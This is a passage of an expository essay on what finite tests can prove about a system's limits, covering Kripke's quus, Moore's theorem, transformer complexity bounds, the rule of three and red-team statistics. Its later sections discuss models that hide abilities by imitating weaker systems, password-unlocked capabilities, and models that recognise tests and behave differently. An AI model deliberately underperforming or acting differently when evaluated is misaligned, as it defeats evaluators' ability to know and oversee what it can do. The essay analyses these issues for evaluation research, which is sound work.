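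Your answer of 125 is some evidence that you were not following this particular quus. But another version departs from addition at a million, another at a billion, and so on. However many sums a person gets right, infinitely many functions match all of those answers but differ from addition on some sum the person has not yet done.

Kripke raised a stranger problem than this one about evidence. His sceptic allows you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your past mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts made it true that you meant addition. You might say that you had learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, as a word that meant counting for small heaps and something else for large ones.

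A natural reply is that what you meant depends on your *dispositions*, which cover what you would have said as well as what you did say. Nobody had asked you for 68 + 57, but if someone had, you would have answered 125. Similarly, a glass may be fragile even if nobody has dropped it.

Kripke answered that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for such numbers, and both functions will then fit all your dispositions equally well. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If what you meant depended only on what you would say, those mistakes would be correct answers to some other function. Kripke added that meaning addition by "plus" settles what you *ought* to answer, whereas a disposition settles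 only what you would answer.

Defenders of the reply can idealise it by saying that you would give the sum if you had a big enough brain and lived long enough. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do, and that they might go mad. If we stipulate that this person would still do what you meant by "plus", we assume what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

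Kripke also considered simplicity. Addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus, and anyone who only wants to predict your next answer has good reason to prefer it. He objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, while the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact. When we judge what someone can do, the problem that matters is usually the weaker one of choosing between hypotheses, so appealing to simplicity is sensible. But the conclusion that someone "can add any two numbers" then rests partly on a preference among hypotheses as well as on the sums they have done.

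Pointing to a machine that embodies addition doesn't settle the matter either. A real calculator has a finite display and parts that wear out. When it prints the wrong digit, we call that a malfunction because we already know which function its designer intended. The machine's behaviour alone, including its breakdowns, would fit some other function perfectly.

### Competence and performance

Linguists face a practical version of this problem. A speaker produces a finite number of sentences in a lifetime, but in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky credited speakers with a grammar that generates infinitely many. He called knowledge of this grammar *competence* and used *performance* for actual speaking and understanding, which also depend on memory, attention and tiredness.

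English allows a clause inside another clause, as in "The rat the cat chased died." Applying the same rule again gives "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died," which most people cannot follow on first hearing. On Chomsky's account, the sentence is grammatical and the rule can be applied without limit, but limited memory keeps listeners from following the result.

The argument that speakers have an unlimited grammar depends on a theory of how they produce and understand sentences. A brain cannot store an infinite list of sentences, but it can store a few rules that apply to their own output. Speakers readily understand sentences they have never met, which a stored list would not explain. If such rules best explain what speakers say and accept as grammatical, speakers have rules that would also generate sentences too long for anyone to say.

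Pencil and paper provide some further evidence. A reader who is lost in the sentence about the dog can work it out by pairing each noun with its verb, and needs no new grammar to do so. If extra memory extends what people can do without extra teaching, then memory was probably what had stopped them. In this respect speakers resemble the clerk with long addition. (Chomsky himself later resisted calling competence an ability. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he argued that an injured speaker can lose the ability to use a language and then recover it without learning the language again, so the knowledge must have been there throughout.)

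Critics reply that a limited grammar would fit the evidence just as well. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Fred Karlsson (2007) examined 119 examples of clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, from seven European languages. The nesting never went deeper than three levels in writing, and multiple nesting was practically absent in speech. A grammar that forbids a fourth level fits all of these sentences as well as Chomsky's does, much as quus fits past sums as well as addition does.

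Chomsky's defenders can answer that psychologists have separate evidence of limits on memory. If those limits already explain why deep nesting is rare, the grammar does not need to ban it as well. This is a good answer where the memory limits are measured independently and predict which sentences people will find difficult. Without such measurements, a linguist could blame any failure on performance, and no observation would count against the claim of unlimited competence.

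In *Recursion and the Infinitude Claim*, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz (2010) questioned whether linguists discovered that languages are infinite. They pointed out that infinity follows from choosing a grammar that builds sentences by repeatable rules. A linguist can instead write a grammar as a set of conditions that any well-formed sentence must meet, such as that every verb has a subject. Those conditions describe the same familiar sentences but leave open how many sentences a language has.

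### The arithmetic of "always" and "never"

Probability theory shows how much an unlimited claim needs besides successes. Suppose that a system has the same unknown chance p of success on every trial, and that its trials are otherwise independent. Pierre-Simon Laplace's starting assumption, the *uniform prior*, treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the trials begin. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all those values:

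∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

For n + m successes in a row, it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m trials all succeed, given that the first n did:

P(next m succeed | first n succeeded) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 99 successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 100/101, or about 0.99. The chance that the next 100 all succeed is only 0.5, and for the next 9,900 it is 0.01. As the number of future trials grows, the chance that they all succeed tends to zero. A longer record of successes only slows this decline, so no number of successes gives "it always succeeds" a probability above zero.

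Laplace applied his formula to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. By the same formula, the chance that it rises every day for another 5,000 years is only about one half. The formula uses only the number of past sunrises, and Laplace added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

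The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out this difficulty in 1918. If a bag contains N balls, and every possible number of white balls is equally likely beforehand, then after n draws that are all white, the chance that all N are white is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This chance is small until n is a large share of N, and scientists have examined only a tiny share of the things their laws cover.

Scientists come to believe general laws on finite evidence, and Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys thought this reasonable in *On Certain Fundamental Principles of Scientific Inquiry* (1921). They concluded that the uniform prior misdescribes scientific reasoning, and that a law must have some probability above zero before the evidence comes in. Infinitely many laws are possible, so they cannot all start with the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. But the probabilities can shrink along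 a list, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed putting the simpler laws nearer the top.

To see the effect, place half the prior belief on "always succeeds" and spread the other half uniformly over p. After n successes, the probability of "always" is

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

For n = 99, this is 100/101. Laplace's formula gave the same figure for the next trial alone, and here it applies to every future trial at once. The only difference is the half that went on "always" at the start. If the starting share is q instead of one half, the result after n successes is q(n + 1)/(qn + 1):

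| Starting probability of "always" | After 99 successes | After 9,999 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Evidence can therefore bring people with quite different starting points close together, as long as none of them started at zero.

The table also assumes that the only alternative to "always" is a fixed chance of failure on each trial, whereas a system with a limit fails only above a certain level of difficulty. Suppose the system either has no limit or succeeds at every level up to some level L and fails above it. Give "no limit" a starting probability of one half, and if there is a limit, let the chance that L is at least n be 1/(n + 1). One success at each level from 1 to 99 again raises the probability of "no limit" to 100/101. But 99 successes at level 1 raise it only to 2/3, because the first rules out a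 limit of zero and the other 98 add nothing. Quus matches addition only up to a limit of this sort, so doing small sums correctly, however often, does not make addition any more probable relative to a quus that departs from it only at large numbers.

Miller uses similar arithmetic to defend infinite power. The protons that physicists have examined fit "all protons have the same charge" and "all protons but one have the same charge" almost equally well, and the second claim has as many versions as there are protons, one for each possible exception. Physicists nevertheless believe the first, so they must give exceptionless claims a much higher prior probability. Miller argues that "God can do anything" is exceptionless in the same way, and that this answers Wynn's point about the many ways of being finite.

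The comparison is weaker than it looks. An exception for one proton would be arbitrary, and physicists have other reasons to think that protons are alike. Given Beaudoin's point about known agents, a limit on power is not arbitrary in that way. Someone who doubts that experience of ordinary agents applies to God may still side with Miller, but then the head start has to come from simplicity alone.

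The same formulas apply to the claim "it never succeeds", with failures in place of successes. Under the uniform prior, the probability of another failure after 99 failures is 100/101, but the probability that the next m trials all fail still tends to zero as m grows. If half the prior belief is on "never" and the rest is uniform, 99 failures raise the probability of "never" to 100/101. Someone who gave "never" no probability at the start cannot reach it by counting failures, but can still conclude that the chance of success is small under the conditions tested. A single later success reduces the probability of "never" to zero, however many failures came before.

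## Mathematical proof: what finite testing can establish when the workings are hidden

Kripke used quus to show that a finite list of sums fits infinitely many functions. Mathematicians have proved a similar result about machines and worked out what a tester must know about a machine for a finite test to determine what it does.

The usual model is the *finite-state machine*. It has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and the latest input determine its output and next state. A tester who can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but cannot look inside, is testing a *black box*.

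### Moore's theorem and the code lock

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that for any sequential machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that behave differently but would have given the same results. Suppose the longest input sequence in the experiment has N symbols. A second machine, built from a copy of the first and a counter, can give the same outputs as the first for N inputs after every restart, and a different output on input N + 1. The experiment never reaches input N + 1, so it cannot tell the two machines apart. Vaandrager and Melse use the same argument in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) to show why no finite set of tests can be enough for a black box if the tester assumes nothing about it.

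Suppose a device has ten digit keys, a reset button and a light. A tester tries every sequence of up to five digits, starting from reset each time, and the light never comes on. There are 111,110 such sequences, but 100,000 runs cover them all, because each five-digit run also tests the shorter sequences it begins with.

The simplest explanation is that no input turns on the light, but a lock that lights up on the code 471902, or on any other six-digit code, would have given the same results. The tester could try all million six-digit codes. If the light stayed off, that would rule out these locks but leave the ten million with seven-digit codes. Each extra digit makes the work ten times longer and still leaves infinitely many possible locks.

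The claim that the light never comes on sets an upper bound on what the device can do. Moore's theorem shows that no finite number of tests in which the light stays off can establish this claim alone. Moore also pointed to the solution, which is to know beforehand that the machine belongs to a smaller class.

### Limiting the number of states

Suppose the tester knows that the device has at most m internal states. The shortest route from reset to any reachable state never repeats a state, so it takes at most m − 1 key presses. One more press tries a key in that state. Entering every sequence of m digits from reset therefore tries every key in every reachable state. If the light stays off throughout, it will stay off for inputs of any length.

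The six-digit lock needs six states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five. So if a device has at most five states and none of the 100,000 five-digit runs opens it, those runs prove that it never opens. A million six-digit runs can prove the same for any device with at most six states.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a general version of this idea, now called the *W-method*. Chow worked at Bell Laboratories and tried it on designs for computer graphics, process control and telephone switching. M. P. Vasilevskii had found much the same result independently. In the form that testers now use, they have a specification with n states and want to know whether a black box with at most m states matches it. Each test starts from reset and joins three pieces:

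(a route to a state, or along one transition) + (up to m − n arbitrary inputs) + (a sequence from W)

The routes cover every state and transition in the specification. The arbitrary inputs are meant to reach any states that the specification lacks. W is a set of input sequences chosen so that, for any two states in the specification, at least one sequence produces different outputs, which lets the tester identify the state that the machine has reached. If a black box passes every test and has no more than m states, it matches the specification on every possible input.

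A turnstile is a small example, with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. A coin unlocks it, and further coins make no difference. A push does nothing if the turnstile is locked; if it is unlocked, the push opens it and it then locks again. The two states respond differently to a push, so W needs only that input. If the black box has at most two states, three tests are enough: push-push, coin-coin-push and coin-push-push.

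A faulty turnstile that locks again on the third coin in a row would pass all three. It has an extra state, though, because it has to distinguish one coin from two. Allowing for three states raises the number of tests to six, and one of these is coin-coin-coin-push, which catches the fault. After that, the number doubles with every further state:

| Most states the turnstile might have | Tests needed by the W-method |
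|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 3,072 |
| 22 | 3,145,728 |

For a machine with k possible inputs, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case total length of the tests as about k^(m − n + 1) × n³, where n is the number of states in the specification and m − n is the number of extra states the black box may have. For a fixed number of extra states, this length grows with the cube of n, but it grows exponentially as extra states are added. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box.

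The hard part is justifying m, the assumed maximum number of states. Chow said it must come from human judgment, usually a guess based on the design. Vaandrager and Melse think there is typically no sensible way to limit a black box to a small number of states, because each extra yes-or-no variable inside it can double the number. Twenty such variables allow more than a million states. The proof depends on the guess being right, and passing the tests doesn't confirm it, because a machine with more states might also have passed.

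Vaandrager and Melse suggest a different assumption, that every state lies within a few inputs of one the tester knows how to reach. If every state of the keypad device is at most five presses from reset, the device could have as many as 111,111 states, and the same million six-digit runs would still determine its behaviour. A lock with a seven-digit code violates this assumption, because its last state is six presses from reset. Vaandrager and Melse proved that two standard families of test, one of which includes the W-method, already give this kind of guarantee, but that three other well-known methods do not always give it.

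The guarantee also depends on less obvious assumptions. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, require the black box to have the same inputs as the specification and to stay unchanged during the experiment. If the reset button is unreliable, the tests no longer start where the tester thinks they do, and the known efficient methods for building a test sequence work only with high probability.

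The number of possible inputs to a language model is limited, but the limit is too large to be useful. A model that reads exactly 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000 possible inputs.

### Rare failures and average rates

A tester might hope to do better by limiting the complexity of a system in some other way. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, showed that one natural limit does not help. They considered Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that take n bits and return one, and let an output of 1 stand for a failure. The evaluator wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail, to within M. Even for circuits of modest size, no strategy can do this reliably with T queries if

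T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

With 40-bit inputs, for example, an evaluator who makes 137 million queries cannot reliably tell a circuit with no failures from one with 2,001.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine choosing the circuit by a coin toss. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on 2,001 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. The queries have at most a one in four chance of hitting that stretch, and if they miss it, the evaluator sees the same results as on heads. Limiting the circuit's size does not rule out such failures. Like the code lock, the circuit needs very little machinery to hide a rare behaviour, because it only has to compare its input with two numbers to check whether the input is in the stretch.

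Other kinds of knowledge can make failures easy to detect. A *parity function* reports whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. If the evaluator knows that failures follow some parity function, then either no inputs fail or exactly half do. If half fail, twenty random queries would miss every failure only about once in a million times. This knowledge helps because it connects results on tested inputs to results on untested ones.

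An evaluator who only wants an average needs no such connection. If the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed source, the failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate for that source, within sampling error, however the system works inside. The estimate doesn't apply to other sources. Wu and colleagues asked how many queries an evaluator needs to estimate a system's *risk profile* with an error of at most ε. The risk profile is the system's failure rate in each of K environments, such as different groups of users.

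In the worst case, the evaluator needs about K/ε² queries, up to a constant factor, because the environments may share no inputs, and then results in one provide no information about another. For 100 environments and an error of five percentage points, K/ε² is 40,000. Finding only the highest failure rate in any environment also takes about K/ε² queries in the worst case, since the evaluator does not know beforehand which environment has it. Counting successes instead of failures gives the same result for the highest success rate, which is one meaning of "the most it can do".

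If the environments overlap, one test set can serve them all. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and each environment uses a different 500 of them, all equally often. The evaluator can draw questions from the full 1,000. To estimate the failure rate in one environment, she gives double weight to the questions that occur there and no weight to the rest. In general, she draws each input z with probability q(z) and weights its result by p(z)/q(z), where p(z) is its probability in the environment of interest. The number of queries is then about

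(1 + V) × log(K/δ) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target accuracy in any environment. V measures how far the environments spread out from the best single sampling distribution:

V = min over q of the largest χ²(p, q), where χ²(p, q) = Σ (p(z) − q(z))² / q(z)

In the example with 1,000 questions, V is at most 1. If V stays the same and δ is 0.05, going from 100 environments to 10,000 multiplies this number of queries by about 1.6, whereas without any overlap the worst-case number grows a hundredfold. But a low average does not rule out a code lock. A device that lights up on one code in a million has a rate of 0.000001, which an evaluator who accepts an error of five percentage points cannot tell from zero.

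### Distinctions the evaluator cannot see

Testing every input would remove Moore's difficulty, but Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that another difficulty would remain, because an evaluator can grade only the differences it can perceive.

Mahran describes any agent, human or model, by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to the agent form a cell, and the cells together form a *partition* of all the inputs. One agent is finer than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and some more. The central assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on which cell the input is in, so it replies the same way to any two inputs it cannot tell apart.

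In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution. The judge sends a solution to an examinee and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from what it sent. Mahran calls this the *echo test*.

Suppose one examinee reads both the reasoning and the final answer. It can ignore the reasoning and always reply with a valid solution that has the same answer. A second examinee reads only the final answer and replies in the same way. Their replies to all 20 solutions are identical, so the judge cannot use these inputs to tell which of them understands the reasoning. The same construction works for any pair of agents in the theory. If every cell of the examinee fits inside a single cell of the evaluator,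 the examinee can work out what the evaluator perceives and answer as if it perceived no more.

A coarser examinee, such as a third one that misreads every 8 as a 3, has no such option. It must give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and to an otherwise identical one ending in 8. The judge can tell the two apart and accepts no single reply for both, so if the judge tries both, the examinee fails at least one.

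A pass on all the inputs therefore shows that the examinee is at least as fine as the judge, which is only a lower bound. It can't distinguish an examinee exactly as fine as the judge from a much finer one, because a finer examinee can choose to give the same replies as a coarser one. Beaudoin's level balance does rule out a heavier object, since a heavier object would have tipped it.

A failure shows that a distinction is missing only if the examinee is *cooperative*, meaning that it passes whenever its partition allows. If a second judge is added who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all 20 solutions apart. A cooperative examinee that can read the reasoning now passes, which proves that it has this ability. One that hides the ability by always replying with a valid solution fails on the ten flawed ones, exactly as an examinee that cannot read the reasoning would.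 The second judge therefore raises the lower bound that a cooperative examinee can demonstrate, but the judges still cannot tell unwillingness from inability. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

An exhaustive test can leave an ability hidden, but a model that never uses its understanding of the reasoning on any possible input will not use it later either, as long as nothing about the model changes. The hidden ability matters if somebody retrains the model, if it later meets an input outside the tested set (such as a password), or if its replies differ in ways the judge cannot perceive. The result therefore matters most for the wider limits, on what a model could do with other inputs or more training.

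Mahran's theorems assume, among other things, that the agent is deterministic and stateless, meaning that it always gives the same reply to the same input and carries nothing over from one test to the next. The code lock breaks this assumption if each key press counts as a separate input, because its response to the sixth digit depends on the first five. Treating the whole sequence as one input fixes this but greatly increases the number of inputs to test.

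Random replies weaken the lower bound. The examinee that cannot tell 3 from 8 could toss a coin each time and pass on both solutions with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Mahran proved that it cannot do better. If the judge tries each solution five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in a thousand.

The theory is also about telling inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but does not guarantee success. A program that only returns its input passes every echo test and can do nothing else. Language models can usually copy their prompts, and Mahran accepts that a system able to copy its input already has the finest possible partition. The lower bound is nearly worthless for such a system, whose wrong answers must come from something other than a failure to tell questions apart.

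Finally, the theorems assume that an examinee can give any reply its partition permits, whether or not it could work that reply out. To imitate a weaker system exactly, a real model would need to know how that system behaves and be able to reproduce its behavior, including its mistakes. Researchers have trained models to do this approximately. If an evaluator could show that a model was unable to imitate a weaker one, or had no tendency to, the evaluator could infer an upper bound from the model's failures. But clumsy imitation does not by itself reveal that a model is imitating, because some other system that really is weak would have given exactly the same replies.

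### Limits from how a system is built

Facts about how a system is built can establish upper bounds that no amount of black-box testing could. Someone with the wiring diagram of the keypad device can read off the code, or see that there isn't one. Similarly, nobody has to test a calculator with an eight-digit display to know that it cannot show a nine-digit number.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in the text in parallel. A longer input gives each layer more work but does not add layers, so the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this into a theorem. They proved that if the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm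 of the input length, a circuit of fixed depth can do anything the transformer does in a single pass. The circuit's size grows only polynomially with the input length, and each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

The theorem holds for every setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It therefore limits what the model could do after any amount of further training with the same architecture, which is a broader claim than any set of test scores could support.

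Showing that a particular task lies beyond the limit, though, usually requires an unproved assumption. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a list of rearrangements made one after another. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in a single pass for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal used another assumption, L ≠ P, which means that some problems with fast solutions need more than a tiny amount of working memory. If that is true, no such transformer can work out the output of every logic circuit in a single pass.

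Both assumptions were unproved when Merrill and Sabharwal published, and neither would follow from a proof that P ≠ NP. If TC⁰ equalled NC¹, their theorem would still hold, but the cup problem would no longer be an example of something a single pass cannot do. Barrington's result is a reason for caution about such assumptions, because it refuted a conjecture by several leading theorists about how little a closely related kind of program could compute.

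One result avoids these assumptions. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu studied a task in which the answer found in each table determines what to look up in the next. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow a chain of as many tables as it has layers unless its width grows as some power of the input length. The power they proved is very small for deep networks, so the result rules out little in practice for a large model.

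The cup problem has a similar weakness as a practical limit. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs halves the list, so the number of layers a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each halving took two layers, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion instructions. The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, but a real model may have enough layers for any list that fits in its input. This does not show that training would find the method.

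A language model can exceed the limit of a single pass by writing down intermediate steps. It produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes the order of the cups after every instruction only has to make one small change at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much this helps as the number of steps grows. If the number grows with the logarithm of the input length, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, suitably built transformers can simulate any finite-state machine, including one that solves the cup problem. If it grows polynomially, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Each rate of growth therefore still has an upper bound, but the bound depends on how many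 tokens the model can write.

External memory can remove even that limit. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to a memory that it could read and write, without changing its weights, and used the combination to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. The machine had 15 states and two symbols, which made only 30 combinations, so Schuurmans could check the model's replies to a finite set of prompts. This finite test supported an unlimited claim because the construction guaranteed that every computation, however long, would consist of steps he had already checked, much as the clerk's long addition repeats the same few sums of single digits.

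An upper bound proved for a single pass therefore does not apply to the same model in a harness with a notepad or a file system. One limit, however, applies no matter how much memory the model has. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A language model with external memory is also a program, so it cannot do this either, though it could still be right about any particular program.

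## Statistics: what repeated failures and best results can bound

Upper bounds derived from a system's design are often too loose to be useful, and some rest on unproved assumptions. An evaluator can still learn something about the system's limits from test results alone. If the system failed every attempt, the number of failures limits how often it can be expected to succeed. When it succeeded to varying degrees, the pattern among its best results may indicate the best result it can achieve.

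### No successes in n trials

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of success on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the observed run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

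p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983, and statisticians now call it the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, and the gap shrinks as n grows.

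Suppose the true success rate is one in a thousand. A tester who runs 300 trials will see no success 74% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. If people then make 10,000 attempts, they should get about ten successes, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. The tester made no mistake, since her upper limit of 1% would allow for a hundred successes in 10,000 attempts. To get a limit low enough that people should expect at most one success, she would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is three times the number of attempts people will make.

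The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, the method will set the limit too low in at most 5% of test series. The probability that this particular system's rate lies below the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such prior knowledge is especially valuable when the event has never happened, because supposedly neutral starting points disagree, as they did about the counterweight. After 300 failures, for example, Laplace's uniform prior gives an expected success rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on rates near zero and one, gives 0.17%.

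The article also warns that using the 95% limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. Suppose nobody has died in the first 30 uses of a new operation, and 2% of patients die in the old one. A hospital that used the 95% limit of 10% as the new operation's death rate would conclude that it was five times as dangerous as the old one, although nothing in the new operation's record suggests that it is worse.

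The rule of three bounds the success rate only for the procedure the tester used. Someone who enters 300 random six-digit codes into the lock that opens on 471902 will almost certainly fail every time. She can correctly conclude that random codes open it less than 1% of the time, but a person who knows the code can open it on every attempt. Likewise, 300 failures with one set of instructions put no limit on a model's success rate with better instructions.

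The rule gives an upper bound on ability if "able" means succeeding more than some fraction δ of the time under stated conditions. About 3/δ consecutive failures under those conditions are then enough to reject the claim that the system is able, but the bound stays above zero however many failures there are.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The upper limit of 0.57% that 520 failures give may be reassuring or useless, depending on how rare the feared event is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. (In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave.) Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget.

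In the main example, the model gives harmful answers either at some elevated rate or at half that rate. If none of n test prompts produces a harmful answer, the evaluator should multiply the odds of the elevated rate by the *likelihood ratio*

Λ = [(1 − p_elevated) / (1 − p_acceptable)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a clean result gives 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then put the elevated rate at 44%. One harmful answer among the 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which would raise it to 61%. The balance between these two results changes with the rate:

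| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Λ for no harmful answers in 520 | Λ for one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Even a single harmful answer favours that rate, because the elevated rate would have produced about five. In the last row, a clean result is almost no evidence either way, because it is likely under both hypotheses. Kaur uses this to answer critics who call safety benchmarks worthless, arguing that a modest benchmark can provide substantial evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

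A benchmark ten times larger can test for a rate only about ten times lower. An evaluator needs about 1.4/p clean trials to halve the odds of the elevated rate p, so 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 trials at a rate of 0.01 and 92,097 at a rate of 0.0001.

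These figures depend on which hypotheses the evaluator compares. If the alternative to a rate of 0.001 is a rate of exactly zero, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, and one genuine harmful answer rules out zero. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce the harmful output under *any* procedure. If testers reproduce such an output using a method with a 5% false-alarm rate, the odds that the model is capable increase by a factor of 20. A clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the benchmark has, because a capable model would probably have passed too.

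A procedure that better distinguishes between the hypotheses can provide more evidence than one with more trials. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure draws out the harmful behaviour if the elevated-risk hypothesis is true, and q₀ the chance if the acceptable-risk hypothesis is true. Each independent failure to draw it out multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur gives the example of a campaign by skilled attackers with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. One unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by nine, while a fixed set of prompts with q₁ = 0.001 and q₀ = 0.0005 would need about 4,400 failures to do the same. A high attack success rate alone does not make a procedure informative. With q₁ still at 0.9, five unsuccessful campaigns would divide the odds by less than eight if q₀ were 0.85. If q₀ were also 0.9, failure would provide no evidence, because the attackers would be equally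 likely to succeed under either hypothesis.

To measure q₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model known to have the ability. If the procedure rarely finds the ability in the control, failing to find it in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. A good result on the control can still mislead if the model under test recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate, and Kaur's values for both rates are illustrative rather than measured from real campaigns.

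These calculations all assume approximately independent trials with a fixed rate. Real benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction, which Kaur treats as a rough approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones if they come in families of ten, and about 153 if they come in families of 25. An attacker who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If a model decides once that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, thousands of clean answers may all reflect that one decision.

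### Estimating an endpoint from the best results

A count of failures can bound how often a system succeeds, but not how well it could ever do. *Extreme-value theory* is used to study that limit from the best of many graded results. It was developed for rare events such as floods, where engineers need to plan for water levels higher than any on record.

Suppose many lifters have each lifted as much as they can, and consider only the lifts above some high threshold t. For a wide range of distributions, the chance that one of these lifts exceeds the threshold by more than x is approximately

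P(lift > t + x | lift > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale, and γ is the *shape parameter*, which determines how quickly large values become rare. If γ is negative, the chance falls to zero at x = σ/|γ|, so the model has a finite endpoint at t + σ/|γ|. If γ is zero or positive, the chance never reaches zero, so the model has no upper limit.

The endpoint is very sensitive to γ. The table below uses a threshold of 100 kg and a scale of 10 kg:

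| Shape γ | Share of these lifts above 120 kg | Share above 130 kg | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6% | 0.4% | 140 kg |
| −0.1 | 11% | 3% | 200 kg |
| 0 | 14% | 5% | none |

With 50 lifts above the threshold, the last two rows predict about five and seven lifts above 120 kg. Chance could easily produce that difference, yet one row implies a limit of 200 kg and the other implies no limit. Estimating an endpoint usually takes hundreds or thousands of results, and the estimate still depends on the assumption that the pattern continues beyond the best result.

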